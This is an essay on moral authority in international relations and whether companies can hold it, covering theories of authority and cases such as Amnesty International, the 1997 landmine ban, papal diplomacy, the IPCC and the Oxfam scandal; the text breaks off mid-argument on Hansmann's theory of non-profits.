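# Moral authority in international relations and whether companies can hold it

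## What moral authority means in international relations

An actor has moral authority when others follow its judgement because they see it as a selfless servant of values they share. In world politics, the term is usually applied to organisations with little other power, such as churches and humanitarian groups. Governments could ignore these organisations with few consequences, but often do not. Scholars of international relations have tried to explain why, and they disagree about whether a company, which has to make money for its owners, can ever have moral authority. The disagreement now matters in practice because the companies that build the most capable AI models say they serve humanity as a whole.

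The dispute between Pope Gregory VII and the German king Henry IV over who could appoint bishops is an unusually clear case of moral authority. In 1076 Gregory excommunicated Henry and declared him deposed. Gregory had no army that could reach Germany, but Henry's princes told the king that they would stop recognising him unless he won absolution within a year. In January 1077 Henry crossed the Alps and stood as a penitent outside the castle of Canossa until Gregory absolved him.

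Hall, in *Moral Authority as a Power Resource* (1997), explains episodes like this one by comparing moral authority with money. Coins buy bread only because everybody accepts them, and armies matter so much between modern states because those states expect to settle their quarrels by self-help. In feudal Europe, people broadly accepted that spiritual principle ranked above worldly advantage, so a pope who could speak for spiritual principle had power. Popes used it to restrain a violent class of knights, launch the crusades and humble emperors. Kings valued moral authority enough to want their own, and by the fourteenth century their side had developed a theory that they held the right to rule directly from God, without the Church in between. Military force still mattered. Henry came back with an army and took Rome in 1084, and Gregory died in exile. Hall claims only that moral authority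 was a resource alongside the material ones, and that it was worth as much as the surrounding society agreed it was.

### Authority, power and bargaining

Authority in general is the standing to have others defer to one's judgement or rules without forcing, paying or persuading them. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), Hurd distinguishes authority from related concepts by identifying three reasons anyone obeys a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed.

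The three motives produce the same outward act but different kinds of order. People who obey out of fear care about the rule only as a guide to what will be punished, so the enforcer has to spend heavily on surveillance and can expect poor compliance wherever it isn't watching. People who obey out of self-interest are accepting a bargain rather than yielding to a threat, because obeying leaves them better off than any other option open to them. But they keep recalculating, and will stop obeying as soon as another option is better. People who believe in a rule have made it part of what they want, so they obey out of habit and have to think only when they disobey. Hurd correctly concludes that it is a mistake to look for legitimacy only where a state acts against its own interests, because a rule that the state has accepted has already changed what it counts as its interests.

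For Hurd, authority exists where power is combined with this kind of belief. He quotes the sociologist Peter Blau, who considered the use of rewards or coercion "prima facie evidence" that a person lacks authority over the people concerned. By this standard, a manufacturer that changes a government's tax policy by threatening to close a plant, or by promising to open one, has a great deal of power over that government but has not shown any authority.

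Legitimacy, as Hurd uses the word, depends on what the follower believes, whether or not the belief is right. A fraud can therefore have moral authority that a saint lacks, so whether a company has moral authority is a separate question from whether it is sincere.

The other feature is that motives are hard to see, sometimes even for the people who have them. In 1994 the UN Security Council was considering sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear programme. Japan opposed them, partly because they would have cut off the money that Koreans in Japan sent home, somewhere between $600 million and $1.8 billion a year in a North Korean economy of about $20 billion. Yet the Japanese government announced in advance that it would abide by whatever the Council decided. Hurd reads this as a sign of the Council's legitimacy, but grants that Japan may have wanted to look like a good citizen because it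 was seeking a permanent seat. He points out that on either reading, Japan knew that other states regarded compliance as a duty.

Krisch (2017), in *Liquid authority in global governance*, describes authority as a triangle in which one actor may defer to a body, reluctantly and out of calculation, because other people recognise that body and will penalise anyone who defies it. This helps explain Henry at Canossa, who may have felt no reverence for Gregory but certainly needed to keep his crown. Gregory's authority influenced the princes, and through them the king. Similarly, a modern government that privately thinks little of a relief agency may still heed it if its voters trust the agency, so explaining the government's deference would require studying the voters.

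### Deference and persuasion

Much of the literature treats authority as command. In David Lake's account, which Krisch quotes, a governor orders subordinates to change their actions and has the right to do so. This fits the Security Council well enough, but not bodies that can only advise or condemn. For those, Krisch and others prefer a definition based on deference. *Who Governs the Globe?* (2010), edited by Deborah Avant, Martha Finnemore and Susan Sell, defines authority as "the ability to induce deference in others".

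Deference differs from fear and payment in the way Hurd describes, and it also differs from agreement. Krisch takes this last distinction from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who distinguished authority from both force and persuasion by argument. To defer is to surrender some of one's own judgement. Suppose a relief agency tells a minister that a famine is coming and the border must open to grain lorries. If the minister's staff check the harvest figures and reach the same conclusion, the agency has persuaded the minister, and an anonymous memo with the same figures would have worked as well. If the minister opens the border because this agency asked, the minister has deferred. Philosophers call this second kind of reason content-independent because, within limits, it would have held if the agency had asked for something else.

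The line between authority and persuasion is less clear in practice than Arendt's formula suggests. Hall and Biersteker, in *The emergence of private authority in the international system* (2002), say that consent to authority can come from "persuasion, trust, or apathy". Including persuasion is mostly compatible with Arendt's view, despite the apparent contradiction, because an audience may need persuading that a body deserves trust and then take its particular judgements on trust. Apathy is harder to reconcile with her view. Hall and Biersteker cite the political economist Susan Strange, who held that non-state actors gain implicit legitimacy when nobody challenges their power. By that loose standard, nearly every large firm has authority, and the word no longer distinguishes actors people follow from those they have merely failed to resist.

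Deference also comes in degrees, and people can defer about what to believe as well as what to do. Someone may accept an organisation's judgement of how serious a danger is but reject its advice on how to respond.

### Why the discipline came late to the idea

For most of the twentieth century, the study of international relations began from anarchy, meaning the absence of any government above states. Writers often treated this as if it meant there was no authority above or beside states either. Hall and Biersteker trace this assumption to Max Weber's definition of the state by its monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. If legitimate authority exists only within states, relations between them can rest only on force or calculation. Accordingly, of the two leading schools, neorealists explained compliance by coercion and neoliberals explained it by self-interest, and neither accounted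 for Hurd's third motive, legitimacy.

Hurd challenged this arrangement with an example central to realism, the sovereign state. Many borders have no balance of armies behind them. Small states survive next to neighbours that could conquer them, and foreign ministries rarely calculate whether an invasion would benefit their country. If only fear and calculation held the system together, we would expect states to test weak frontiers much more often than they do. Hurd concluded that most states accept the rule against intervention as legitimate, and that a system with such rules is not, strictly, an anarchy. The argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as the case against the rival explanations, but it did shift the burden of proof. Hurd also argued that the difficulty of proving a belief in legitimacy does not justify assuming self-interest, which is just as hard to prove. The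 same rule should apply to arguments about companies, where people tend to accept cynical explanations without evidence.

Research on authority outside the state began to grow quickly only around the turn of the millennium, which Krisch attributes mainly to the growth of private rule-making in the world economy. The literature on private authority (authority held by a body that is neither a state nor an organisation of states) therefore covered companies from the start, but it did not settle which kind of authority they have.

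### Three typologies, and where they put companies

Hall and Biersteker sort private authority into three types. Market authority belongs to firms, industry bodies that set standards, and markets themselves. Moral authority belongs to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and transnational religious movements. Illicit authority belongs to mafias and mercenary armies, which in some places provide the order and guarantees that states do not.

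In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore identify four kinds of authority in international organisations such as the UN refugee agency. Rational-legal authority comes from holding an office under impersonal rules, delegated authority from states, moral authority from standing for widely shared principles, and expert authority from specialised knowledge.

Avant and her co-editors widened the field to all kinds of "global governors", including corporations. Desentis's (2019) summary of *Who governs the globe?* lists their five sources of authority. Institutional authority comes from a position in an established organisation, and delegated authority is lent by someone higher up. Expert authority rests on knowledge. Principled authority, another name for moral authority, rests on the values an actor embodies. Capacity-based authority rests on others' belief that an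 actor can do the job competently.

| Typology | Kinds of authority | Where companies stand |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and Biersteker, 2002 | Market, moral, illicit | Under market authority; moral authority goes to NGOs and religious movements |
| Barnett and Finnemore, 2004 | Rational-legal, delegated, moral, expert | Outside the scheme, which describes international organisations |
| Avant, Finnemore and Sell, 2010 | Institutional, delegated, expert, principled, capacity-based | Among the governors, with no source reserved for other kinds of actor |

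The top and bottom rows classify authority on different grounds. Hall and Biersteker sort by type of actor, so a company counts as a market authority almost by definition, and we cannot learn from their scheme whether firms are incapable of moral authority or whether nobody looked for it. Avant and her colleagues sort by the reason for deference, and one governor can draw on several reasons at once. The International Monetary Fund, for example, has institutional authority and hires economists from famous universities to add expert authority. These sources of authority can also conflict, as when UN experts complain that the organisation's procedures get in their way.

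In the *Conclusion* to their volume, Avant, Finnemore and Sell (2010) report that they had expected the form of a governor (NGO, corporation, state) to explain a good deal, but these categories "produced far fewer regularities than we expected". Governors' relationships with constituencies and with other governors explained more. This gives some support to the idea that a company could hold moral authority, but falls well short of showing that one does. In the volume's chapter on corporations in war zones, for instance, nobody defers to a company because it seems selfless. UN-affiliated advocacy groups drew the firms into conflict prevention, and Pinto (2013), in a *Book Review* of the volume, notes that the groups did so by appealing to the firms' own interests, since mining and oil companies have much to lose from a war.

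Pinto also objects to calling institutional position, expertise, principle and the rest sources of authority rather than influence. For Pinto, real authority requires a right to rule backed by coercive power, which only states have. The disagreement is partly over a word, since the definition based on deference does not require force. But the objection matters, because the concept of authority explains nothing if every actor that affects an outcome counts as an authority. Scholars who drop the requirement of force therefore need another way to distinguish authority from influence.

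More recently, Mende (2023) has argued that businesses take on governing roles that are neither distinctly public nor distinctly private, and has proposed "business authority" as a separate category. Under this proposal, companies are no longer classed only as market actors, but it remains open whether business authority has any moral content.

### The parts of moral authority

Barnett and Finnemore's account of international bureaucracies supplies most of a definition of moral authority. According to a paraphrase on E-International Relations, a website for students of the field, such a body must appear to serve a valued social purpose and present itself as impersonal and neutral, serving others rather than exercising power. Barnett and Finnemore add that real neutrality is impossible because every organisation serves some set of values. Moral authority therefore depends on whether an organisation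 appears to meet these conditions and whether others accept that appearance.

Moral authority on this account has three parts: a claim to serve values the audience shares, a claim to be disinterested (to have no personal or financial stake in the advice or the cause), and an audience that accepts both claims. An actor can have some of these parts without the others. A tobacco company that campaigns against smuggled cigarettes may serve a value everyone shares, but it has an obvious stake in the cause. A hermit may want nothing for himself but preach a creed nobody else holds. An honest campaign group with an attractive cause and no stake in it may still lack an audience because no government has heard of it.

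A company's moral authority will depend mostly on its claim to be disinterested, and theorists do not all think that claim equally necessary. In *Four Conceptions of Authority in International Relations* (2022), a review in the journal *International Organization*, Jorg Kustermans and Rikkert Horemans distinguish authority as contract, domination, impression and consecration. Roughly, contract means that people accept a governor in return for something they want, such as order. Domination means that they have come to regard a superior's power as proper. Impression means that the holder's qualities or conduct inspire their respect, and consecration means that the community ties the holder to something it treats as sacred.

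Only consecration requires selflessness. A party to a contract has to deliver, and may profit from doing so. Domination can rest on habit. Selflessness can impress people, but learning, courage or success may impress them just as much. Someone who speaks for a sacred thing and appears to use it for private gain, however, damages the connection that gave their words force. Gregory's party understood this, and the sale of church offices was among the abuses it fought hardest. How far a company's profits count against its moral authority therefore depends partly on which conception one has in mind, and people who argue about corporate moral authority do not always say which they mean.

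### Telling moral authority from influence

Pinto's problem of separating authority from influence has a workable answer if one asks three things of any supposed case of moral authority.

1. Does the audience defer? It must do or believe something that it otherwise would not have. Praise, invitations and respectful coverage are not enough.
2. Does it defer on the speaker's word? If the audience checked the argument and agreed with it, that was persuasion. If it feared a penalty or expected a reward, that was power or a bargain.
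3. Is the speaker's perceived selflessness the reason? An audience may take someone's word because of knowledge, legal office or a commanding place in an industry, and these are authority of other kinds. A useful check is to ask what would happen if the audience discovered that the speaker stood to gain. Moral authority should drop sharply. Expert authority may survive, as it does when patients trust a surgeon who charges for the operation.

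Evidence of why states comply will seldom be clear. Hurd considers several ways to find out, including counting how often they comply, listening to the reasons they give, studying their excuses when they break a rule, and watching who comes to the aid of an institution under threat. Each has an obvious weakness, and stated reasons are the easiest to fake. States can also have mixed motives, so the answer to the third question will often be "in part".

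Japan's 1994 promise meets the first two conditions fairly well, since the government committed itself before it knew what the Council would decide. It fails the third because Council decisions legally bind UN members, Japan wanted a seat, and nobody supposed that the Council's members were acting selflessly. The German princes of 1076 come closer. They acted on the sentence of Gregory, who could not compel them and who claimed to speak for God and to want nothing for himself. But some of the princes, especially the Saxons, had recently revolted against Henry and were glad of a reason to get rid of him, and Gregory had a stake in who appointed the bishops.

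## How NGOs, churches and expert bodies win and lose moral authority

An organisation that wants others to think it selfless has to give them visible evidence, because they can't see its motives. The NGOs and religious movements to which Hall and Biersteker assign moral authority usually do this by giving something up, such as government money or the freedom to take sides. Scientific bodies that advise governments have adopted similar restrictions, although their authority comes mainly from their knowledge.

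### The tactics of campaigning NGOs

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) is the standard account of how campaigners in different countries work together to influence governments. It identifies four tactics. Information politics means finding facts that a government would rather hide and getting them quickly to people who can use them. Symbolic politics means choosing a person, event or image that lets a distant audience understand what is happening. Leverage politics means persuading a stronger actor to apply pressure on a weak group's behalf. Accountability politics means holding a government to promises it has already made.

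Campaigners used several of these tactics against the military government that took power in Argentina in 1976. Soldiers were secretly abducting people, and officials denied holding them. Amnesty International sent a mission that November and published its findings the following year. Mothers of the missing marched in white headscarves outside the presidential palace in Buenos Aires, which gave foreign newspapers an image to print. Human rights groups took the evidence to Washington, and the United States cut its military aid. The best-known case of accountability politics comes from the Soviet Union, which signed human rights commitments at Helsinki in 1975. The next year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to report on whether the Soviet government was keeping them.

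These tactics rely on moral authority to different degrees. An activist who quotes a government's own treaty to it does not need to be trusted, because anyone can read the treaty. A cut in military aid is material pressure, though American legislators may have voted for it because they trusted the people who brought them the evidence. Information politics depends most on trust. A newspaper reader in London could not inspect an Argentine prison, and had to decide whether to believe Amnesty or a government that blamed the reports on a foreign campaign against Argentina.

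### Amnesty International's self-denying rules

Amnesty won much of that belief through careful research. It also bound itself by unusual rules, which Hopgood (2007), in *The Politics of Moral Authority*, describes after a year of fieldwork in its London headquarters. The British lawyer Peter Benenson founded Amnesty in 1961 to help "prisoners of conscience", people in jail for their beliefs who had neither used violence nor advocated it. Members wrote letters to governments asking for the prisoners' release. Anyone could join, and any such prisoner anywhere could become a case, so Amnesty could not claim to represent a nation, a class or a party. It claimed instead to have no interest of its own, and its staff built their working methods around that claim:

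- Each local group took on three prisoners at a time, one from the West, one from the communist East and one from the developing world.
- Nobody did research or campaigned on their own country, and some people could not work on their partner's country either.
- Reports contained no emotive language, not even adjectives and adverbs, and passed through many hands before publication.
- The annual report did not rank countries, and staff monitored how many column inches each one received.

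According to Hopgood's 2006 essay *Amnesty International*, Amnesty's older staff were also reluctant to take money from states, companies or foundations because they feared it would tie the organisation to worldly interests.

Each of these rules had a drawback. People usually know their own country best, so the own-country rule deprived Amnesty of its most knowledgeable researchers, but it also meant that a government could not dismiss a report as the work of its domestic opponents. The balance between blocs meant that some groups spent their time on a Western prisoner when conditions elsewhere were worse, but neither side in the Cold War could as easily call Amnesty a tool of the other.

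Nelson Mandela's case tested Amnesty's rules almost immediately. Amnesty would not adopt him as a prisoner of conscience because he supported violent resistance, and it would not condemn apartheid because it considered apartheid a political question. It got round this by extending its work to fair trials and decent prison conditions, which allowed it to lobby for prisoners from Mandela's party, the African National Congress. The episode shows how far Amnesty would go to keep its claim of impartiality, though many people would now say it was wrong to take no position on apartheid.

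By 1977, when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, Amnesty had the kind of standing that earlier theorists describe. Hopgood quotes a 2003 internal report on Amnesty's image, which said that people could believe what Amnesty said because Amnesty had said it. This is almost a definition of content-independent authority. The report also said that proper research had to support every statement, so Amnesty was not asking for blind faith.

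Hopgood distinguishes this moral authority, which rests on the trust people give a judge or witness for being detached from every side, from what he calls political authority, which rests on the trust they give an advocate for openly taking a side. Amnesty's reformers wanted it to be more of an advocate. They questioned the use of its reputation if it could not do more to change the world, and its ineffectiveness during the atrocities in Bosnia and Rwanda strengthened their case. In 2001 Amnesty dropped its narrow mandate, and by 2006 it was working on economic and social rights and debating abortion. Hopgood's book on Amnesty, *Keepers of the Flame*, presents its internal life as a long struggle between these reformers and staff who wanted to preserve its moral authority.

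Hopgood thinks that each kind of authority undermines the other. Nearly everyone agrees that torture is wrong, so a body that speaks only about torture can plausibly speak for everyone. People disagree about abortion, so a body that takes a position on it becomes one more party to the dispute. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence that Amnesty has lost moral authority in this way is weaker. Amnesty had 1.7 million members in 2003 and now counts more than ten million supporters, but membership is a poor measure of moral authority because an advocate can gain followers while losing everyone else's respect. A better test would be whether governments and opponents still believe what Amnesty says, which Hopgood could not establish from fieldwork among its staff.

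A dispute over Ukraine in 2022 shows that an organisation can also lose its audience by being detached. That August, Amnesty accused Ukrainian forces of endangering civilians by basing troops in schools and hospitals. Its Ukrainian office, which had played no part in the research, objected, and the office's head resigned. Many Ukrainians saw even-handedness towards a country under invasion as a moral failure. Organisations that ask people to take their word must also be accurate, and a review that Amnesty commissioned found that it had not properly substantiated its central claim.

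Hopgood's *The Sword and the Cross* argues that Human Rights Watch, Amnesty's large American counterpart, draws its real legitimacy from its closeness to American power, money and values, and that this counts for nothing outside the United States. That judgment seems too harsh, since Human Rights Watch was one of the six groups that founded the campaign against landmines, which won over most of the world's governments but not Washington.

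### The landmine ban of 1997

Scholars often study moral influence on subjects like human rights or the environment, where governments may feel they have little to lose. In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, Price (1998) chose landmines as a harder case because states are supposed to decide for themselves what weapons they need. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for generations, and nearly all armies had stocks of them.

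The campaign to ban landmines began with information about the people they injured. In the early 1990s, surgeons and aid workers in countries such as Cambodia and Afghanistan were treating farmers and children who had stepped on mines left over from old wars. The International Committee of the Red Cross collected figures from its hospitals, and six NGOs formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Few governments had considered mines a problem until then. The campaigners acted as norm entrepreneurs, people who try to persuade others to adopt a new standard of proper behaviour.

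The campaigners next attached their demand to rules that governments already accepted, a technique that Price calls grafting. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, and a mine can be set off by either a soldier or a civilian. Campaigners also compared mines to chemical weapons, which most states had already renounced. These arguments made a ban look like the consistent application of an old principle.

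The campaigners then reversed the burden of proof. Defence ministries had to explain why they needed a weapon that maimed so many civilians, whereas normally campaigners have to show why an army should give one up. Some ministries struggled to do so. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study, written with military experts, which concluded that mines had been of limited use in past wars. The finding helped ministers who wanted a ban to answer their own generals.

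Official talks under a UN weapons convention worked by consensus, so any major military power could block a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and in 1996 the talks produced only modest restrictions. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a full ban, and those that were willing began negotiating one. Campaigners took part in the final talks in Oslo. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean border, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty.

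Axworthy gave the campaigners much of the credit. In an Oslo speech quoted in a Nautilus Institute paper, he named civil society as one foundation of "a profound democratization of international politics". His praise is weak evidence because the campaigners were his allies, and the campaigners themselves give governments a large share of the credit. In *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Williams, who coordinated the campaign, stresses its close cooperation with small and middle-sized states. Canada supplied a negotiating process that no NGO could have set up.

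The speakers' moral authority almost certainly helped win governments over to the treaty, because they appeared selfless. Surgeons and amputees had no commercial motive for demanding it. If makers of mine-clearing equipment had presented the same hospital figures and demanded the same treaty, ministers would have looked for such a motive before they looked at the figures. But the campaign also persuaded ministries with casualty figures and a military study that they could check for themselves, and it had leverage through Canada and its allies. Some governments probably signed because others were signing.

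The treaty also shows the limits of this influence. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which thought they might need mines, never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Those five had followed the rule for years and destroyed their stocks, so it had some effect on them, but they gave it up when they believed their survival might depend on mines.

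### The Holy See and the climate encyclical

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has a standing that no NGO can match. International law treats it as a sovereign entity, it exchanges ambassadors with more than 180 states, and it has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since 1964. Its territory, Vatican City, covers less than half a square kilometre. In the 1929 treaty with Italy that created Vatican City, the Holy See promised to stay out of worldly rivalries between states unless the parties jointly asked it to make peace. It reserved the right to use its "moral and spiritual power".

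In 1978, Argentina and Chile were close to war over islands in the Beagle Channel, at the tip of South America. A court of arbitration had awarded the islands to Chile, but Argentina had rejected the ruling. Pope John Paul II sent a cardinal to mediate, and both governments stepped back from fighting. The pope proposed a settlement in 1980, but Argentina's generals would not accept it. The two countries signed a treaty only in 1984, after the generals had lost power and Argentine voters had approved the terms in a referendum. The pope could hold off a war between two Catholic countries, partly because he had no claim to the islands, but he could not make a reluctant government accept his proposal.

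Researchers have better evidence about the pope's authority over the public. In June 2015 Pope Francis issued *Laudato si'*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) that endorsed the scientific consensus on climate change and called action on it a moral duty. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) analysed telephone interviews with 2,755 Americans, including an extra sample of 711 Catholics. Interviewers reached 1,381 people in the week before the release and 1,374 in the two weeks after it. The study compared people who had heard of the encyclical with those who had not.

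On average, people who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned about climate change than people who had not. Liberals who knew of it were more concerned than other liberals, but conservatives who knew of it were less concerned than other conservatives, so the differences cancelled out in the average. Catholics showed the same pattern as everyone else. The difference was small, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.1 (0 means no relationship), compared with about 0.3 for political leaning by itself.

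The researchers also asked how credible Francis was when he spoke about moral obligations on climate change. Catholics rated him higher than non-Catholics did. But among conservative Catholics, those who had heard of the encyclical rated him lower than those who had not, while among liberal Catholics, those who had heard of it rated him higher. Apparently, some believers whose church and politics conflicted responded by trusting the pope less on this subject. Landrum and colleagues (2017), whose findings the Annenberg Public Policy Center summarised, reached a compatible conclusion: people's politics influenced how credible they found Francis, and they accepted or rejected his message accordingly.

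This comparison cannot show that the encyclical caused the difference, because people with strong views on climate change may have been more likely to hear about it. Li and colleagues therefore looked at 602 people interviewed both before and after the release. Only 175 had learned of the encyclical in between, and their views on climate change did not become significantly more polarised. Their ratings of the pope's credibility again shifted with their politics, although conservative Catholics seemed less willing than other conservatives to lower their rating of him. So there is fairly good evidence that listeners discounted the pope, but much weaker evidence that he pushed conservatives further towards denial.

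A separate experiment on 1,212 American adults had more favourable results. Researchers briefly exposed some respondents to Pope Francis and compared their answers with those of the rest. The exposure made people, especially Republicans, more likely to call climate change a moral issue, and made Democrats feel more personally responsible for it. Because this was an experiment, prior interest in the subject is a much less likely explanation. But the effect may have been short-lived, since the researchers thought the exposure mainly reminded people of what they already knew of the pope's views.

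The two results can be reconciled because Li and colleagues asked mostly about facts, such as whether human activity was warming the planet and whether scientists agreed on it, while the experiment asked about morality and responsibility, on which a pope's word carries more weight. Catholic Republican politicians made the same distinction in 2015. Jeb Bush said he did not take economic policy from the pope, and Rick Santorum thought the Church should leave science to scientists.

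Francis's conservative critics on climate policy doubted that he shared their values, and some radio hosts accused him of sympathy with Marxism. Hardly anyone suggested that he stood to make money from the policy, so suspicion of a financial motive does not explain the resistance. A speaker with nothing to gain can still lose an audience that has come to associate the cause with its political opponents. A pope who takes up a newer subject, as Leo XIV did with AI in 2026, may find fewer listeners who have already made up their minds.

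### Expert bodies and the climate panel

The standard definition of an epistemic community, which Peter Haas gave in 1992, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project to which they apply their knowledge. They also share values, so they are not neutral technicians. Haas argued that an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, would withdraw from the debate if the evidence turned against it.

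Haas developed the idea by studying efforts to clean up the Mediterranean in the 1970s and 1980s. Algeria at first regarded pollution control as a luxury for rich countries, but its position changed after marine scientists and their allies gained influence inside the government. Haas found that the countries where such experts were best established supported the clean-up most. On his account, the experts changed what governments thought their interests were. But it is hard to tell from outside whether officials deferred to the scientists or learned from them.

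The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988, gives expert advice through a formal procedure. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, who assess the published literature without pay from the panel. The panel does no research of its own. Its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

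The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an error had damaged its reputation. Its 2007 report had warned, without good evidence, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Critics were also attacking the chair's outside business ties, and a review by the world's science academies recommended stricter rules. Authors and officials must now declare any current professional or financial interest that could seriously impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. They update the declaration every year, and a committee can exclude anyone whose conflict it cannot resolve.

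The policy treats a strong opinion differently from a conflict of interest. A scientist who has publicly argued for a carbon tax may still be an author, and the panel deals with bias by choosing author teams with a range of views. Working for an energy company does not automatically exclude someone either, and ExxonMobil scientists have helped to write the panel's reports. Critics have also objected to authors from NGOs. In 2011 the panel publicised a scenario in which renewables supplied nearly 80 per cent of the world's energy by 2050. It emerged that a Greenpeace employee had led the underlying study and helped to write the relevant chapter. This raised doubts about the panel's work because Greenpeace had a cause to advance, even though it did not stand to profit as an energy company would.

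A stake in the outcome damages an expert's authority less than it would Amnesty's or the pope's, because others can check findings, for example by repeating the work or looking at the expert's record. Moral judgements are much harder to check this way, so the character of the person making them matters more.

Expertise also cannot settle many questions that governments have to answer. The IPCC can estimate how far the sea will rise if the world warms by two degrees, but its methods cannot determine how much a coal-mining region should sacrifice so that an island country survives. A climate scientist may have a good answer, but nobody is obliged to accept it because the scientist understands the atmosphere.

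Michael Zürn's *A Theory of Global Governance* (2018) makes expert authority central to world politics. Zürn argues that states know their own information is limited, so they defer to bodies that know more. Those bodies mostly make requests instead of giving orders, and states keep monitoring them and can withdraw their trust. Pouliot (2020), in *Global governance in the age of epistemic authority*, doubts that states defer to international organisations because the organisations know better, since politics often overrides expertise. He also asks how requests could produce lasting hierarchies when expert authority is so open to challenge. He argues that much of global governance still rests on practices that people follow more from tradition than from reflection.

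The climate panel's record partly supports Pouliot's first doubt. Governments have accepted its findings sentence by sentence for decades while adopting policies that fall well short of their own climate targets. They defer to the panel much more on what is happening than on what to do about it.

### What the Haiti scandal cost Oxfam

In February 2018 *The Times* reported that staff of the British charity Oxfam had paid for sex in Haiti while working there after the 2010 earthquake. Oxfam had investigated in 2011. It had dismissed four people, and three others, including the country director, had resigned, but the charity had not told the public that the misconduct was sexual. The concealment did as much damage as the misconduct, because it suggested that Oxfam had put its reputation ahead of the people it was there to help.

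About 7,000 regular donors cancelled their payments to Oxfam in under two weeks. Penny Mordaunt, the British minister for international development, said that an aid organisation without "moral leadership" could not be a government partner, and Oxfam agreed to stop bidding for new British government money. It had received about £32 million from her department in the year to March 2017. By June it was planning savings of £16 million, and Haiti had withdrawn the British charity's permission to work there.

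People turned away from Oxfam after the scandal because of what they had learned about its character, as one would expect if its standing was partly moral. It had not lost expert authority, since its engineers knew as much about water supply as before. But the damage was smaller than one would have thought from the headlines. Oxfam's total income held up at first, at a little over £400 million a year, which suggests that many funders either forgave it or had always valued its competence more than its virtue.

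The Oxfam story's wider effect on charities is also hard to detect. In surveys for the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, the public's average trust in charities fell from 6.7 out of 10 in 2014 to 5.7 in 2016 and 5.5 in 2018. Most of the fall came before the Oxfam story, after earlier scandals over fundraising and mismanagement. By 2020 the score had risen to 6.2.

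### The authority trap

An organisation that avoids scandal may still find its authority hard to use. Sarah Stroup and Wendy Wong argue in *The Authority Trap* (2017) that most international NGOs have very little authority and only a handful, such as Amnesty, Oxfam and the conservation group WWF, have it with several audiences at once. The leading NGOs have to satisfy governments, companies, the public and other NGOs, which want different things, so they tend to ask for changes that none of these audiences will strongly resist. Stroup and Wong call the results "vanilla victories". A small radical group can demand much more because it has no such standing to protect, but few powerful people listen to it.

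In Hopgood's account, Amnesty's old guard limited the subjects it spoke on so that it could be uncompromising about torture. Stroup and Wong also describe organisations that speak on many subjects and moderate what they say about each. In their argument, an NGO can hold back a demand to protect its access to ministers. That motive has little to do with money, but critics who say that NGOs are as self-interested as companies can point to it.

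It is difficult to tell whether leading NGOs become moderate to keep their authority or governments grant authority mainly to groups that were already moderate. In either case, the groups with the most authority would ask for the least. The landmine campaign only partly fits this pattern, because it included well-known organisations but held out for a ban without exceptions. It could do without US support because Canada and other governments were ready to go ahead anyway.

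## The view that seeking profit rules out moral authority

The organisations with the best claim to moral authority have mostly earned it by giving something up. Amnesty's older staff were wary of money from companies and governments, and the climate panel's authors declare their financial interests. A company can copy some of these restraints, but its owners expect a return, and it can't give up profit permanently and remain a business. On one view, no company can therefore have moral authority, however decent its managers are.

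This view may mean that companies can't be selfless, or only that people won't believe they are. Disbelief would be enough to deny a company moral authority, because moral authority depends on what an audience thinks. But disbelief comes in degrees, so if most people distrust most companies, corporate moral authority will be rare but could still exist.

### Why theorists put companies under market authority

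Cutler, Haufler and Porter's *Private Authority and International Affairs* (1999) collects studies of firms that set international rules for themselves and others. The subjects include telecommunications standards, internet commerce, bond ratings and insurance against political risk, according to Buthe's *Governance through private authority*, which reviews the book alongside one by Hall and Biersteker.

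People can have good reasons to defer to companies without thinking them selfless. A company whose technical standard dominates has market authority, because phone makers must adopt the standard for their phones to work with everyone else's. A rating agency has expert authority, because lenders believe it can tell who will repay, so finance ministers worry about its opinion. Investors keep using its ratings even though they know that borrowers usually pay for them. Companies can also have delegated authority, for example when a government lets an industry write its own safety rules.

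Hall and Biersteker argue that governments help to create market authority. A leader who tells voters that global markets leave no choice about the budget is treating markets as an authority, and can also blame the markets for the cuts. Their examples of such authority include banks renegotiating a country's debts and firms choosing where to build. Under Hurd's distinctions, these examples are closer to bargaining power, but either way the companies' influence does not depend on their character.

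Neither book tests a company's claim to moral authority, so none of this shows that a company can't have it. Cutler and colleagues ask whether firms that make rules are supplying something the public needs or keeping governments out of their business, but a firm could do either out of self-interest.

The classification is still weak evidence that corporate moral authority is uncommon. If states often deferred to companies because the companies seemed selfless, scholars of private authority would probably have needed a category for it early on. The best explanation of why such deference would be rare comes from economics.

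### Hansmann and the donor who cannot check

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked why non-profits exist in a market economy, where companies can supply almost anything. He answered that buyers sometimes can't tell whether they got what they paid for, a problem he called contract failure. In such cases, he argued, buyers have reason to prefer a seller that can't keep the money it saves by cheating them.

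A non-profit is such a seller because the law forbids it to pay its surplus to the people who control it, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. It may make a surplus and pay its staff reasonable salaries, but it must keep the surplus or spend it on its purposes, whereas a company can pay its surplus to shareholders.

Overseas aid shows how the argument works. Suppose a donor in Leeds gives £100 to send grain to a famine abroad, and the organisation promises to spend £85 of it on grain and transport. The donor will never see the grain. The families who receive it don't know what the donor paid for, so they can't complain if less arrives.

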